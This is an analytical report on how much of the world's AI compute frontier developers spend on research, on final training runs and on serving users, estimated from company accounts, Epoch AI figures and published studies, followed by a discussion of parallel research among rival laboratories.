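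In 2025 OpenAI spent more than two and a half times as much on R&D as on the cost of revenue. That ratio overstates the difference in compute, because R&D includes researchers' pay and shares. Payments to Microsoft are a better guide, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Microsoft received about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue but only 55 percent of its R&D expense. The other $8.6 billion of R&D would have gone on pay, compute from other suppliers and anything else the researchers needed.

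Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion is most likely the cost of training models. It probably also includes experiments, since OpenAI records both as R&D. If so, research made up 62 percent of what OpenAI paid Microsoft.

Epoch AI has nevertheless described OpenAI's 2025 compute as split about evenly between research and serving users. The two readings are compatible if they rest on different definitions of serving. One way to get a roughly even split is to subtract the whole $7.5 billion cost of revenue from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. That leaves $8.8 billion for research, or 54 percent. Subtracting the marketing payments to Microsoft as well leaves 51 percent. This method probably understates research, because some of the cost of revenue isn't compute.

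The Microsoft figures have a similar weakness. Microsoft received $17.2 billion from OpenAI, which is more than OpenAI's reported compute bill from all suppliers. Either the reported bill is too low or some of the payments were for something other than compute, such as a share of OpenAI's revenue. If $2 billion of the payments under cost of revenue were not for compute, research would account for 70 percent of the remaining payments.

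OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents exclude Microsoft's Azure machines. Including them could also make the split about even, since it would reduce research's share from 62 percent to as little as 49 percent.

The largest remaining uncertainty is the cost of serving free users. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to Sacra, and many of them pay nothing. If OpenAI records the cost of serving them under cost of revenue, the calculations above already include it. If OpenAI records it under sales and marketing, the calculations may miss some of it, because that expense grew fivefold in 2025 and less than a tenth of it went to Microsoft. If $2 billion of that expense paid for compute from other suppliers, the research share would fall from 62 to 55 percent. But the calculations also leave out research compute from other suppliers, and including it would raise the research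 share.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that research took 50 to 65 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2025, down from 74 percent in 2024. The accounts also suggest a shift toward serving users, since the cost of revenue grew 2.8-fold while R&D spending grew 2.5-fold. The trend at Anthropic was the opposite. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI has far more users who bring in little or no money.

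These proportions can change within months. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video-generation app, partly to move the compute to coding and business products. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke of hard decisions about which projects to shelve because compute was scarce. Sora's compute was due to go to other users, but OpenAI could have given it to its researchers instead.

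### Smaller developers and the other three

Developers with few customers use an even larger share of their compute for research. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The table shows their revenue and costs, as compiled by Epoch AI.

| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |
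| Research compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other costs | $86 million | $48 million |
| Research as a part of compute | 79% | 95% |

Both companies are much smaller than the frontier developers. Z.ai's research compute cost about 15 percent of what Anthropic spent on research and internal use in the same six months. A developer has to build a model before selling it, so a very high research share is unsurprising early on. Both companies also release models that anyone can download, and when another business runs one, the compute cost appears in that business's accounts.

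OpenAI's accounts show the research share of its compute spending falling as it gained customers, as one would expect. Anthropic's accounts don't show this decline, because its serving costs rose much more slowly than its revenue. The remaining revenue, along with money from investors, was available for research.

The parent companies of Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI don't publish a comparable split. Epoch AI's central estimates are that about 600,000 of DeepMind's 1.58 million H100-equivalents ran Gemini models for business customers at the end of 2025, which would leave at most about 62 percent for research. The Gemini app, which passed a billion monthly users in August 2026 according to Sacra, must have used some of the rest, so half seems a reasonable guess for research.

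Evidence on the other two developers, SpaceXAI and Meta, is weaker. SpaceXAI was able to rent out all of Colossus 1, so its own customers probably didn't need much compute. Meta runs its main business, recommender systems, outside Superintelligence Labs. Both may therefore use a large part of their compute for research, perhaps 70 percent.

Weighting these guesses by each developer's compute gives an average research share of 60 percent. The guesses are 57 percent for OpenAI, 63 percent for Anthropic, 50 percent for DeepMind and 70 percent each for Meta and SpaceXAI. The average could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent, mainly because only two of the five values come from company accounts. For example, if Meta and SpaceXAI used only half of their compute for research, the average would be 55 percent.

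### Does inference take most AI compute?

These figures seem to contradict the common claim that inference now takes most AI compute. The usual argument for that claim, made in Tom's Hardware's article on Colossus 1, is that a company trains a model once but has to run it continuously, and needs more compute with every new user and request.

The argument works for a single model that stays in use for a long time, but frontier developers keep training new ones. If models less than six months old bring in most of a developer's revenue, training is a continuous expense, just as serving customers is. Which expense is larger depends on how many users the developer has and how much it chooses to invest in research.

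Some of the disagreement is about terminology, because research also involves a lot of inference. Suppose a developer uses 35 percent of its compute to serve users and 65 percent for research. If half of the research compute runs existing models, inference accounts for 67.5 percent of the total. Research and inference would then each take up more than half of the developer's compute.

A more useful version of the claim for the whole industry is that most AI compute serves users. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, more than 8 million would have had to serve users for this to be true. Frontier developers had 6.1 million and used perhaps 40 percent of them, or 2.4 million, to serve users. Everyone else had almost 10 million and would have had to use at least 5.6 million of them, or about 57 percent, for the same purpose.

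That is quite likely. Microsoft's machines for OpenAI models serve users, and so do the chips of companies that run open-weight models. Chips used for recommender systems also serve users much of the time, although the owners have to train those systems too. But smaller developers also train models, and about two thirds of these 10 million H100-equivalents have no identified users. The claim is probably true of the industry but not of Anthropic in early 2026.

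The usual evidence for the industry figure is weak because most of it concerns growth. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March 2026. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's newest chips also rose by 48 percent in two months, and several companies limited how much their customers could use. These changes suggest that demand for inference rose sharply, but they don't show what share of the world's compute was used for it.

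Revenue growth can be a misleading guide to how a developer splits its compute. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, while the share of its compute used to serve customers fell from 44 percent to at most 27 percent. Token counts are also unreliable, because the compute needed per token varies between models and falls as developers make them more efficient. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, costs about 40 percent less per task than Opus 5 because of both lower prices and better efficiency.

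Direct evidence would be a record of how many hours each chip spent on research and on serving customers. Developers could compile one for their own machines. Cloud providers would find it harder because they know who rents their chips but may not know whether a customer is training a model or running one.

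## How much research compute goes into the models that are released?

Frontier developers probably use about 60 percent of their compute for research, but most of that never goes into a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 and, for periods ending in 2025, 22.6 percent of MiniMax's and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's.

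A final run includes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, and post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools. If a company releases both a base model and a refined version of it, Denain and Wu count the base model's training only once.

### From operations to dollars

The calculation divides the cost of a company's final runs by its total spending on research compute. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their totals when they went public. MiniMax spent $141 million from October 2024 to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million from July 2024 to June 2025. For OpenAI, the calculation uses Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for 2024. Companies pay for training some months before they release the model, so Denain and Wu compare each spending period with the models released in a period one quarter later. For example,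 they compare MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released from January to December 2025.

They have to estimate the cost of the final runs. For most models they start from the number of arithmetic operations that the training required:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. Multiplying peak speed by utilization, and then by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, gives the operations one chip completes in an hour. Dividing the run's total operations by this number gives the chip-hours the run needed.

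Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, took between 10 and 50 trillion trillion operations. An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so at 25 percent utilization it completes about 890,000 trillion an hour. If training GPT-4o took 20 trillion trillion operations on these chips, it would have required about 22.5 million chip-hours and cost about $45 million at $2 per chip-hour.

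The result depends heavily on the inputs. Denain and Wu allow utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour. GPT-4o would have cost $12 million with the highest utilization, lowest price and fewest operations, and $280 million with the opposite extremes. All three inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together, so Denain and Wu draw 50,000 random combinations to see how the errors add up. In each draw, they apply the same price and utilization to all of a company's models, because they think these depend mostly on the market and the period. An error in the price therefore shifts the cost of every model in the same direction and doesn't average out.

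Epoch AI has better evidence about the chip cluster used to train GPT-4.5, the largest model in OpenAI's total, than about the number of operations. It estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. A run on 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $480 million, so OpenAI's 9.6 percent figure depends mainly on GPT-4.5.

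### How wrong could the shares be?

Each of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value. If the errors are unrelated, the 80 percent range for the model's cost is about $200 million to $750 million, or 4 to 15 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending. The final run's share also depends on the number of years over which OpenAI spread the cost of research compute. It falls to 7 percent if OpenAI used four years instead of two, and rises to 12 percent if OpenAI didn't spread the cost at all.

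MiniMax's share is even less certain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The final runs of MiniMax's non-Hailuo models come to about $17 million, or 12 percent of its research compute spending. Adding Hailuo 02 raises the share to 16 percent at its lowest cost and almost half at its highest. The 12 percent is probably too low for the non-Hailuo models, because Denain and Wu excluded Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but couldn't exclude the experiments behind them.

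Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside suppliers. Including the hardware it owns would probably lower the share that went into released models. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. The geometric midpoint of the appendix range is about a third of that of the main-text range, so using the appendix range would make this part of the training cost about three times as much.

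These are also shares of spending, and chips do less useful work per dollar in experiments, where they often sit idle between runs or while someone fixes a bug. Suppose final runs take 10 percent of the money at 30 percent utilization, and everything else runs at 15 percent. Final runs then perform 18 percent of the operations. Counting operations would therefore narrow the gap between experiments and final runs, although Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) say in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that it would widen the gap.

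Their own study is still the best check on Denain and Wu because it measured chip-hours directly. It tracked the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, through every stage of training.

| Stage | All chip-hours | Final runs | Part spent on experiments and failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68% |
| Later training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2.48 million | 0.06 million | 97% |
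| Training on example answers and preferences | 0.37 million | 0.02 million | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 0.12 million | 92% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 82% |

Final runs therefore took 18 percent of the chip-hours, well within the range of the three companies. The Olmo models are far smaller than frontier models, but a very different method gave a similar result, so the low shares are unlikely to be an artifact of the cost formula.

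### What the rest of the money buys

Much of the other compute goes into small-scale tests. A developer might train ten small models on different mixtures of code, books and web pages, and use the best mixture for the large model. For Olmo 3, the stage that included most of this work used 2.4 million chip-hours on experiments, nearly twice as many as the final pretraining runs. Developers also do larger trial runs, called derisking runs, to check whether a method still works at greater scale before they commit a whole cluster to it for months.

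Reinforcement learning needs its own trials, because developers have to choose the tasks, the scoring rules and many settings. These trials take a lot of compute because the model generates so much text. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the chips that updated the model spent about three quarters of their time waiting for attempts to finish.

The table leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data because the institute did that work on slower chips. Energy use allows a rough comparison, and by that measure generating the data took slightly more than the final runs. Including it lowers the final runs' share of the energy from 19 to 16 percent. At a commercial developer, the compute outside the final runs also includes what was spent on complete models that the developer decides not to release.

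Nobody has published a breakdown like this for a frontier developer. The most detailed one for any project is in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the training logs for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Design and tuning took 71 percent of the compute, debugging and failed runs almost 14 percent, and final training less than 4 percent. Another 11 percent went to safety analyses and ablations, which remove one feature of a model to see how much it contributed.

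Moshi's low final-run share seems to come partly from its novelty. The final run accounted for 15.5 percent of the compute used for its fairly standard language model, but only 3.9 percent of that used for pretraining the main speech model and 0.9 percent of that used for the component that converts sound into tokens. Kyutai was also a new laboratory building everything from scratch. If novelty has the same effect elsewhere, a developer trying a new approach should have a lower final-run share than one refining a familiar one.

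The share of compute used for final runs can also fall as training becomes more complicated. For earlier Olmo models, final runs took about half of the compute, according to Morrison and colleagues, or two thirds, according to López-Rauhut and colleagues. Olmo 3 added several stages of post-training, and each one needed its own experiments.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows that the compute used in a final training run can be a misleading measure of effort. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

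Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then learned to use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering, which made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million and $2 million. The research behind the new methods cuts the cost of the final run by almost 90 percent, but that cost doesn't include the research itself.

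OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that would have required more training data and more experiments than OpenAI had the compute or time to run. Competition from Anthropic, whose models had been better at coding, gave OpenAI a reason not to wait. A shortage of research compute may therefore have made GPT-5's final training run smaller.

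OpenAI's audited accounts support the claim that research grew. Zitron reported that total research and development expense, which includes pay, rose 2.5-fold in 2025. Of this, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, probably mostly for compute, which is somewhat more than the projected $9 billion. Judging OpenAI's effort only by its flagship model's final training run would have wrongly suggested that it was shrinking.

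Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the training budget. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. This is hard to check from outside. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024.

A reasonable central estimate is that final training runs used 10 percent of frontier developers' research compute at the end of 2025, though anything from 5 to 20 percent is plausible. The only direct evidence from the frontier is for OpenAI in 2024. Evidence from GPT-5 suggests that the share may have fallen since, while evidence from MiniMax and Olmo 3 suggests that some developers have higher shares. Shares of spending or chip-hours are better here than shares of operations, because the estimates of developers'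 compute count every working chip in full, however busy it is.

### Do experiments advance the frontier?

Experiments advance the frontier mainly through algorithmic progress, which lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But this progress also required researchers, and people disagree about whether researchers or experiments limit it.

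The argument for compute is that ideas are easy to propose but take a lot of compute to test. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so developers have to run some experiments near the scale of their best models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. If so, a laboratory that could run only small experiments would miss many of the most important improvements.

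The opposing argument is that good researchers can make progress with fewer and smaller experiments, because they choose better ideas and design better tests. They can also extrapolate from small models to large ones, and may get better at it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think that progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. This is plausible, but progress would probably also slow a lot with a tenth of the chips.

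Developers' budgets can't settle the question. Compute costs Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai more than salaries and all other expenses combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. But that spending includes the compute used to serve customers. A large compute bill also doesn't prove that compute is the scarcer input, because a company that manages its budget well shifts money between chips and researchers until the last dollar achieves about as much on either.

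Developers' responses to price changes are more informative. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how strongly developers shift between compute and researchers when their relative price changes. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to 2 percent more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, so plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if σ is below 1, so adding more of one achieves little unless the other grows too.

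Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers from two versions of their model. When they measure research compute directly, σ is 2.58, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes. When they measure the number of experiments a developer could run at the scale of its latest models, σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

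An invented example shows how the same history can support both. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and a lab ends up with 100 times as much research compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen more than proportionally to the fall in price, which gives a σ of 2. Now suppose the lab's largest models also need 100 times as much compute. A full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much, because it uses 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, but the number of these experiments per researcher hasn't changed, so σ is zero.

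The second version applies if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. This is the case even if a test at a thousandth of full scale is always good enough, because the test has to grow as the models do. The first version is closer to the truth if researchers keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of full scale.

The data don't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this assumption means that a company can run the same number of full-scale experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

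Denain and Wu's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs in 2024, nearly 30 times the assumed ratio. A constant error of that kind wouldn't affect σ, but the ratio has probably been rising, as the experience with Olmo and GPT-5 suggests. The first version's result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers its σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1.

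Later work hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and say that more data is needed on how large experiments have to be. They also cite estimates that the returns to research effort are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. At those values, 10 percent more effort eventually makes algorithms about 12 to 19 percent more efficient. These estimates are fairly good evidence that research advances the frontier, but they don't separate the contribution of chips from that of people.

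Separating research compute from research labor may not matter much for past spending, because both grew quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the number of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If the two inputs are complements, a sudden jump in research compute would achieve less than past increases did unless research labor also jumped. AI systems that write code and run experiments might provide that labor, but they need compute too, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute developers use this way.

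### When to use each measure

The final run is the right measure for rules that apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and for working out how large a cluster a developer needs. It also gives a rough lower limit on the cost of reproducing a model for a competitor that already knows what works. What to count can be unclear, because a developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one.

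Research compute is still the better measure of how much money goes toward making models more capable. Some of this compute is lost to bugs and other waste that a better-organized laboratory could avoid, but no laboratory can know in advance which experiments will fail.

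## What share of AI spending does this come to?

At the end of 2025, research by the five frontier developers used about 23 percent of the AI compute running worldwide, and their final training runs used about 2 percent. Both figures come from multiplying the estimates in the table.

| Step | Central value | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips running worldwide | 16 million H100-equivalents | 12 to 20 million | Estimated sales, minus an assumed delay of one quarter |
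| Chips the five developers use | 6.1 million | 5.2 to 7.5 million | Estimated, with large assumptions for Google and Meta |
| Developer share | 38% | 30 to 50% | Calculated |
| Part of their compute for research | 60% | 50 to 70% | Estimated from accounts for two developers, assumed for three |
| Research share | 23% | 17 to 31% | Calculated |
| Part of research compute in final runs | 10% | 5 to 20% | Estimated for OpenAI in 2024, assumed for the rest |
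| Final-run share | 2.3% | 1 to 5% | Calculated |

Multiplying the lowest values gives a research share of 15 percent, and multiplying the highest gives 35 percent. The table's range is narrower because the inputs are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. It assumes that each input has about a 90 percent chance of lying within its own range and that the errors are unrelated.

All of these rows are estimates. The closest to direct measurements are companies' own figures, such as OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, Anthropic's compute bill or the number of chips in SpaceXAI's data centers. OpenAI and SpaceXAI account for 2.4 million of the developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's 1.2 million depends on a competitor's memo, and the remaining 2.6 million depend on guesses about how Google and Meta divide their chips.

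The part of the estimate based on company accounts is smaller but more reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research, which is 11 percent of the world's running compute. OpenAI alone accounts for about 6 percent, or a little over 5 percent if, as Epoch AI thinks, it split its compute evenly between research and serving users. So even without the guesses about the other three developers, frontier research takes roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute.

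### Which input matters most?

The next table shows how the research share of 23 percent changes when one input is varied at a time. The ranges for individual developers are Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals.

| Input | Changed to | Research share |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the developers' compute used for research | 50% or 70% | 19% or 27% |
| Chips running worldwide | 20 million or 12 million | 18% or 31% |
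| The same, with DeepMind and Meta adjusted to match | 20 million or 12 million | 21% or 28% |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.0 million or 2.5 million | 21% or 26% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs' compute | 0.6 million or 1.6 million | 21% or 26% |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.3 million or 2.2 million | 21% or 24% |
| Anthropic's compute | 0.8 million or 1.7 million | 22% or 25% |

Changing the installation delay moves the research share by about 7 percentage points, slightly less than changing the research fraction does. The second row makes the number of running chips look like the most important factor because it leaves out the delay's effect on DeepMind's and Meta's totals. If every chip sold were already running, DeepMind would have about 2.3 million H100-equivalents and Meta's laboratory about 1.3 million, both well above the central estimates.

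Together, Google and Meta make the estimate more uncertain than any single row shows, because we have to guess both how many chips their laboratories get and how much of that goes to research. The research share would range from 19 percent, if both laboratories were at the low end of their intervals, to 29 percent, if both were at the high end.

Most of the evidence suggests that DeepMind uses more compute for research than this report's central estimate of about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's spending on shared AI research that DeepMind used roughly a million, though it considers this weak evidence. But a million for research and 600,000 for Gemini's business customers would use up the median estimate of DeepMind's total compute, 1.58 million, and leave nothing for the Gemini app. So DeepMind either has more compute than that or does less research than Alphabet's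 accounts suggest. If SemiAnalysis is right that 40 percent of Google's compute goes to training at DeepMind, the worldwide research share rises to about 26 percent.

SpaceXAI's compute hardly matters, since moving it across its whole interval changes the result by less than one percentage point.

The final-run share depends far more on the fraction of research compute that goes into final runs than on any other input. Raising that fraction from 5 to 20 percent raises the final-run share from 1.1 to 4.6 percent, while raising the research fraction from 50 to 70 percent raises it only from 1.9 to 2.7 percent. If the whole frontier resembled OpenAI in 2024, MiniMax or Z.ai, the final-run share would be between 2 and 5 percent.

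### Comparing research bills with capex

A simple check on the estimate, in dollars, is to divide developers' research spending by the $410 billion of capex that the four largest hyperscalers reported for 2025.

OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute that year, according to Epoch AI, or $10.6 billion if all its research and development payments to Microsoft were for compute. Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion. Together, the two companies spent between $12.4 and $15 billion, or 3 to 4 percent of the $410 billion. Their share of the world's compute was higher, at 11 percent.

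Research spending is still a small share of capex when defined more broadly. OpenAI's research and development expense, including pay, was $19.2 billion, according to Zitron. Anthropic's total operating expenses, including the cost of serving customers, were $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Together these come to $31.8 billion, or just under 8 percent of capex, which far overstates research spending.

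The gap exists mainly because capex buys equipment that will last for years, while a research bill covers one year's use. At the prices and lifetimes discussed earlier, $30 billion of equipment costs its owner about $6.9 billion a year, so a tenant who used all of it for a year might pay a quarter of the purchase price. Capex was also growing fast, and many of the chips bought in 2025 did little or no work that year, so they add to capex without adding much to anyone's research bill.

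The comparison also leaves out three of the five developers, Google, Meta and SpaceX, because they don't publish what their laboratories spend on research compute. These laboratories account for about half of the research compute in the central estimate.

Two other differences make the ratio too high instead of too low. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rent includes the cloud companies' profit, and the broader research expense includes staff salaries and stock. None of this money buys chips, so removing it would widen the gap.

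A fairer comparison is between a year's use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research compute and a year's use of the world's stock of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that this stock tripled in 2025. If the running stock also tripled, from about 5.3 million to 16 million H100-equivalents, it averaged about 9.7 million over the year. At $1.60 an hour, renting one H100-equivalent all year costs about $14,000, so renting the average stock would have cost about $136 billion. The two companies' research compute comes to between 9 and 11 percent of that.

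This is close to the 11 percent we get from counting chips. The agreement is encouraging, but the methods aren't fully independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock. The price is also uncertain. Epoch AI cites long-term contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent in August 2025, while OpenAI's bill implies about $1.70 at the end of the year. A price of $1.30 would give 11 to 14 percent, and $1.70 would give 9 to 10 percent.

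### Converting compute into dollars

A research share of 23 percent of compute equals 23 percent of the money only if the developers' compute costs the same as everyone else's. Otherwise we have to adjust for the price:

research share of dollars = research share of compute × (developers' cost per H100-equivalent-hour ÷ world average cost)

For example, a laboratory that has a fifth of the world's compute but pays half the average price for it accounts for a tenth of the money spent on compute.

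The cost of an H100-equivalent hour differs a lot among the five developers. OpenAI's cloud bill implies about $1.70, while Anthropic's implies about $1.00 if it had 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says DeepMind probably pays less than $1.00 because it uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's margin. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's latest TPU costs 44 percent less per hour than a GB200, even though their peak speeds are similar. For Meta, the only available figure is the price of its rented chips, about $1.34.

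If DeepMind's compute costs 90 cents an hour and SpaceXAI's costs the same as Meta's, the five developers' research compute costs an average of about $1.27 an hour. If the world average is $1.45, the middle of the contract prices, research falls from 23 percent of compute to 20 percent of spending. This adjustment is probably a little too large, because Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and its low costs also reduce the world average.

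Research by frontier developers therefore accounts for around 20 to 23 percent of the yearly cost of AI compute. About 80 cents of each dollar of hyperscaler capex goes to AI, so 16 to 18 cents goes to frontier research and slightly less than 2 cents to final training runs. These amounts include a proportional share of the cost of buildings and power equipment.

The estimate of 16 to 18 cents is also based on the assumption that companies will use the chips they are buying now in the same way as the chips running at the end of 2025. The developer share has probably risen since then, so the true figure for late 2026 may well be higher.

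If researchers' pay is included, it has to be added to both research spending and total spending. At end-of-2025 prices, the five developers' research compute cost about $41 billion a year, out of about $203 billion for all AI compute. If their researchers' pay and other research costs came to another $20 billion, the share would rise from 20 to 27 percent. The $20 billion is a guess, but a plausible one, since OpenAI had up to $11 billion of non-compute research expense in 2025. A complete total would also include pay at all the other companies that work on AI, which would bring the share back down.

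### Other published estimates

In an earlier estimate of the developer share, from May 2026, Epoch AI put OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI at 20 to 30 percent of the world's running compute, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta at roughly 15 percent. The total of 35 to 45 percent is consistent with the 38 percent used here, as expected, since both figures come from Epoch AI. The earlier estimate doesn't include a research share.

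Only Dean (2025) seems to have published figures that cover the whole chain. They appear in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean modeled a leading company on OpenAI and assumed that it would have 9 percent of the world's compute from July 2025 to February 2026 and use 40 percent of that for training runs, or 3.6 percent of world compute. By the estimates used here, OpenAI's final runs took only about 0.6 percent.

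Most of this disagreement is about how compute is used within research. Dean's company uses 40 percent of its compute for training runs, 20 percent to generate synthetic data, 5 percent for experiments and 3 percent for AI systems that help its researchers. All four uses count as research compute here. They add up to 68 percent of the company's compute and 6.1 percent of the world's, almost exactly the figure for OpenAI.

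The two estimates therefore agree on how much compute goes to research but disagree on how much of that compute goes to experiments. Dean's "training runs" are broader than final runs because they include attempts to reach the next generation of models, whether or not a company releases the result. Dean estimates that OpenAI used an average of 100,000 H100s for training throughout 2024, which would cost about $1.75 billion at $2 an hour per GPU, while Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final runs cost under $500 million.

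I trust the lower figure more as an estimate of final runs. Dean describes the breakdown as a best guess, while Denain and Wu worked from reported spending. The chip-hours recorded for Olmo 3 also support a low share.

Dean also attributes less compute to Google's and Meta's laboratories. In Dean's account, each used about 30 percent of its parent's compute at the end of 2024, and the five developers together had 21 percent of the world total. Some of the gap between 21 and 38 percent comes from real growth during 2025. But if we apply Dean's 30 percent to the chips Google and Meta were running at the end of 2025, the developer share drops to 32 percent and the research share to 19 percent.

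Dean's projections for 2025 contain the same gap between compute and capex. In them, the leading company spends $12.5 billion on compute while the world spends $400 billion on AI data centers. Its research compute costs about 2 percent of that $400 billion, even though it uses 6 percent of the world's AI compute.

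## Do rival laboratories waste money by working in parallel?

Frontier research took about 23 percent of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, but that figure is the total for five developers who keep most of their experiments secret from one another, so they are probably paying for some of the same discoveries several times. The share of the world's AI compute that advances the frontier would be about 6 percent if the other four only repeated what OpenAI, the largest of the five, had already tried, and the full 23 percent if no two developers ever ran the same experiment.

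Since the 1950s, economists have developed a good deal of theory about when parallel research is worth paying for, but there is less evidence from AI itself.

### When does parallel research pay?

Nobody knows in advance which research project will succeed, so it can be sensible to pay for several attempts at the same problem even though most will prove unnecessary. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study of US Air Force research policy, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages of development. He thought the case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which approach was best, and faced prototype costs that were small compared with the cost of the whole system.

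Frontier AI developers also want large advances and are unsure how to get them. But their prototypes aren't cheap, since final training runs take only about a tenth of research compute. Paying for five complete research programs is therefore much more expensive insurance than Nelson recommended.

Parallel work can still be good value. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models a race in which each firm pays for a chance at a discovery and only the first to succeed wins the prize. Suppose a laboratory working alone would need five years on average. Five such laboratories, working independently, would produce the first success after one year on average. Loury's firms pay everything at the start, so five cost five times as much as one. But if they paid by the year and all stopped once one had succeeded, five laboratories would spend the same total on average as one, and the discovery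 would come four years earlier.

Firms in Loury's model waste money because each ignores the losses it imposes on its rivals. When a firm spends more, it raises its own chance of winning partly by lowering theirs. Each firm therefore spends more than is best for the group, and too many firms enter the race. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980), Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that competition in research speeds up innovation, possibly beyond the point that is best for society.

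The problem is smaller in AI than these models predict, because a developer can come second and still earn large revenues, as long as it doesn't fall so far behind that its customers leave.

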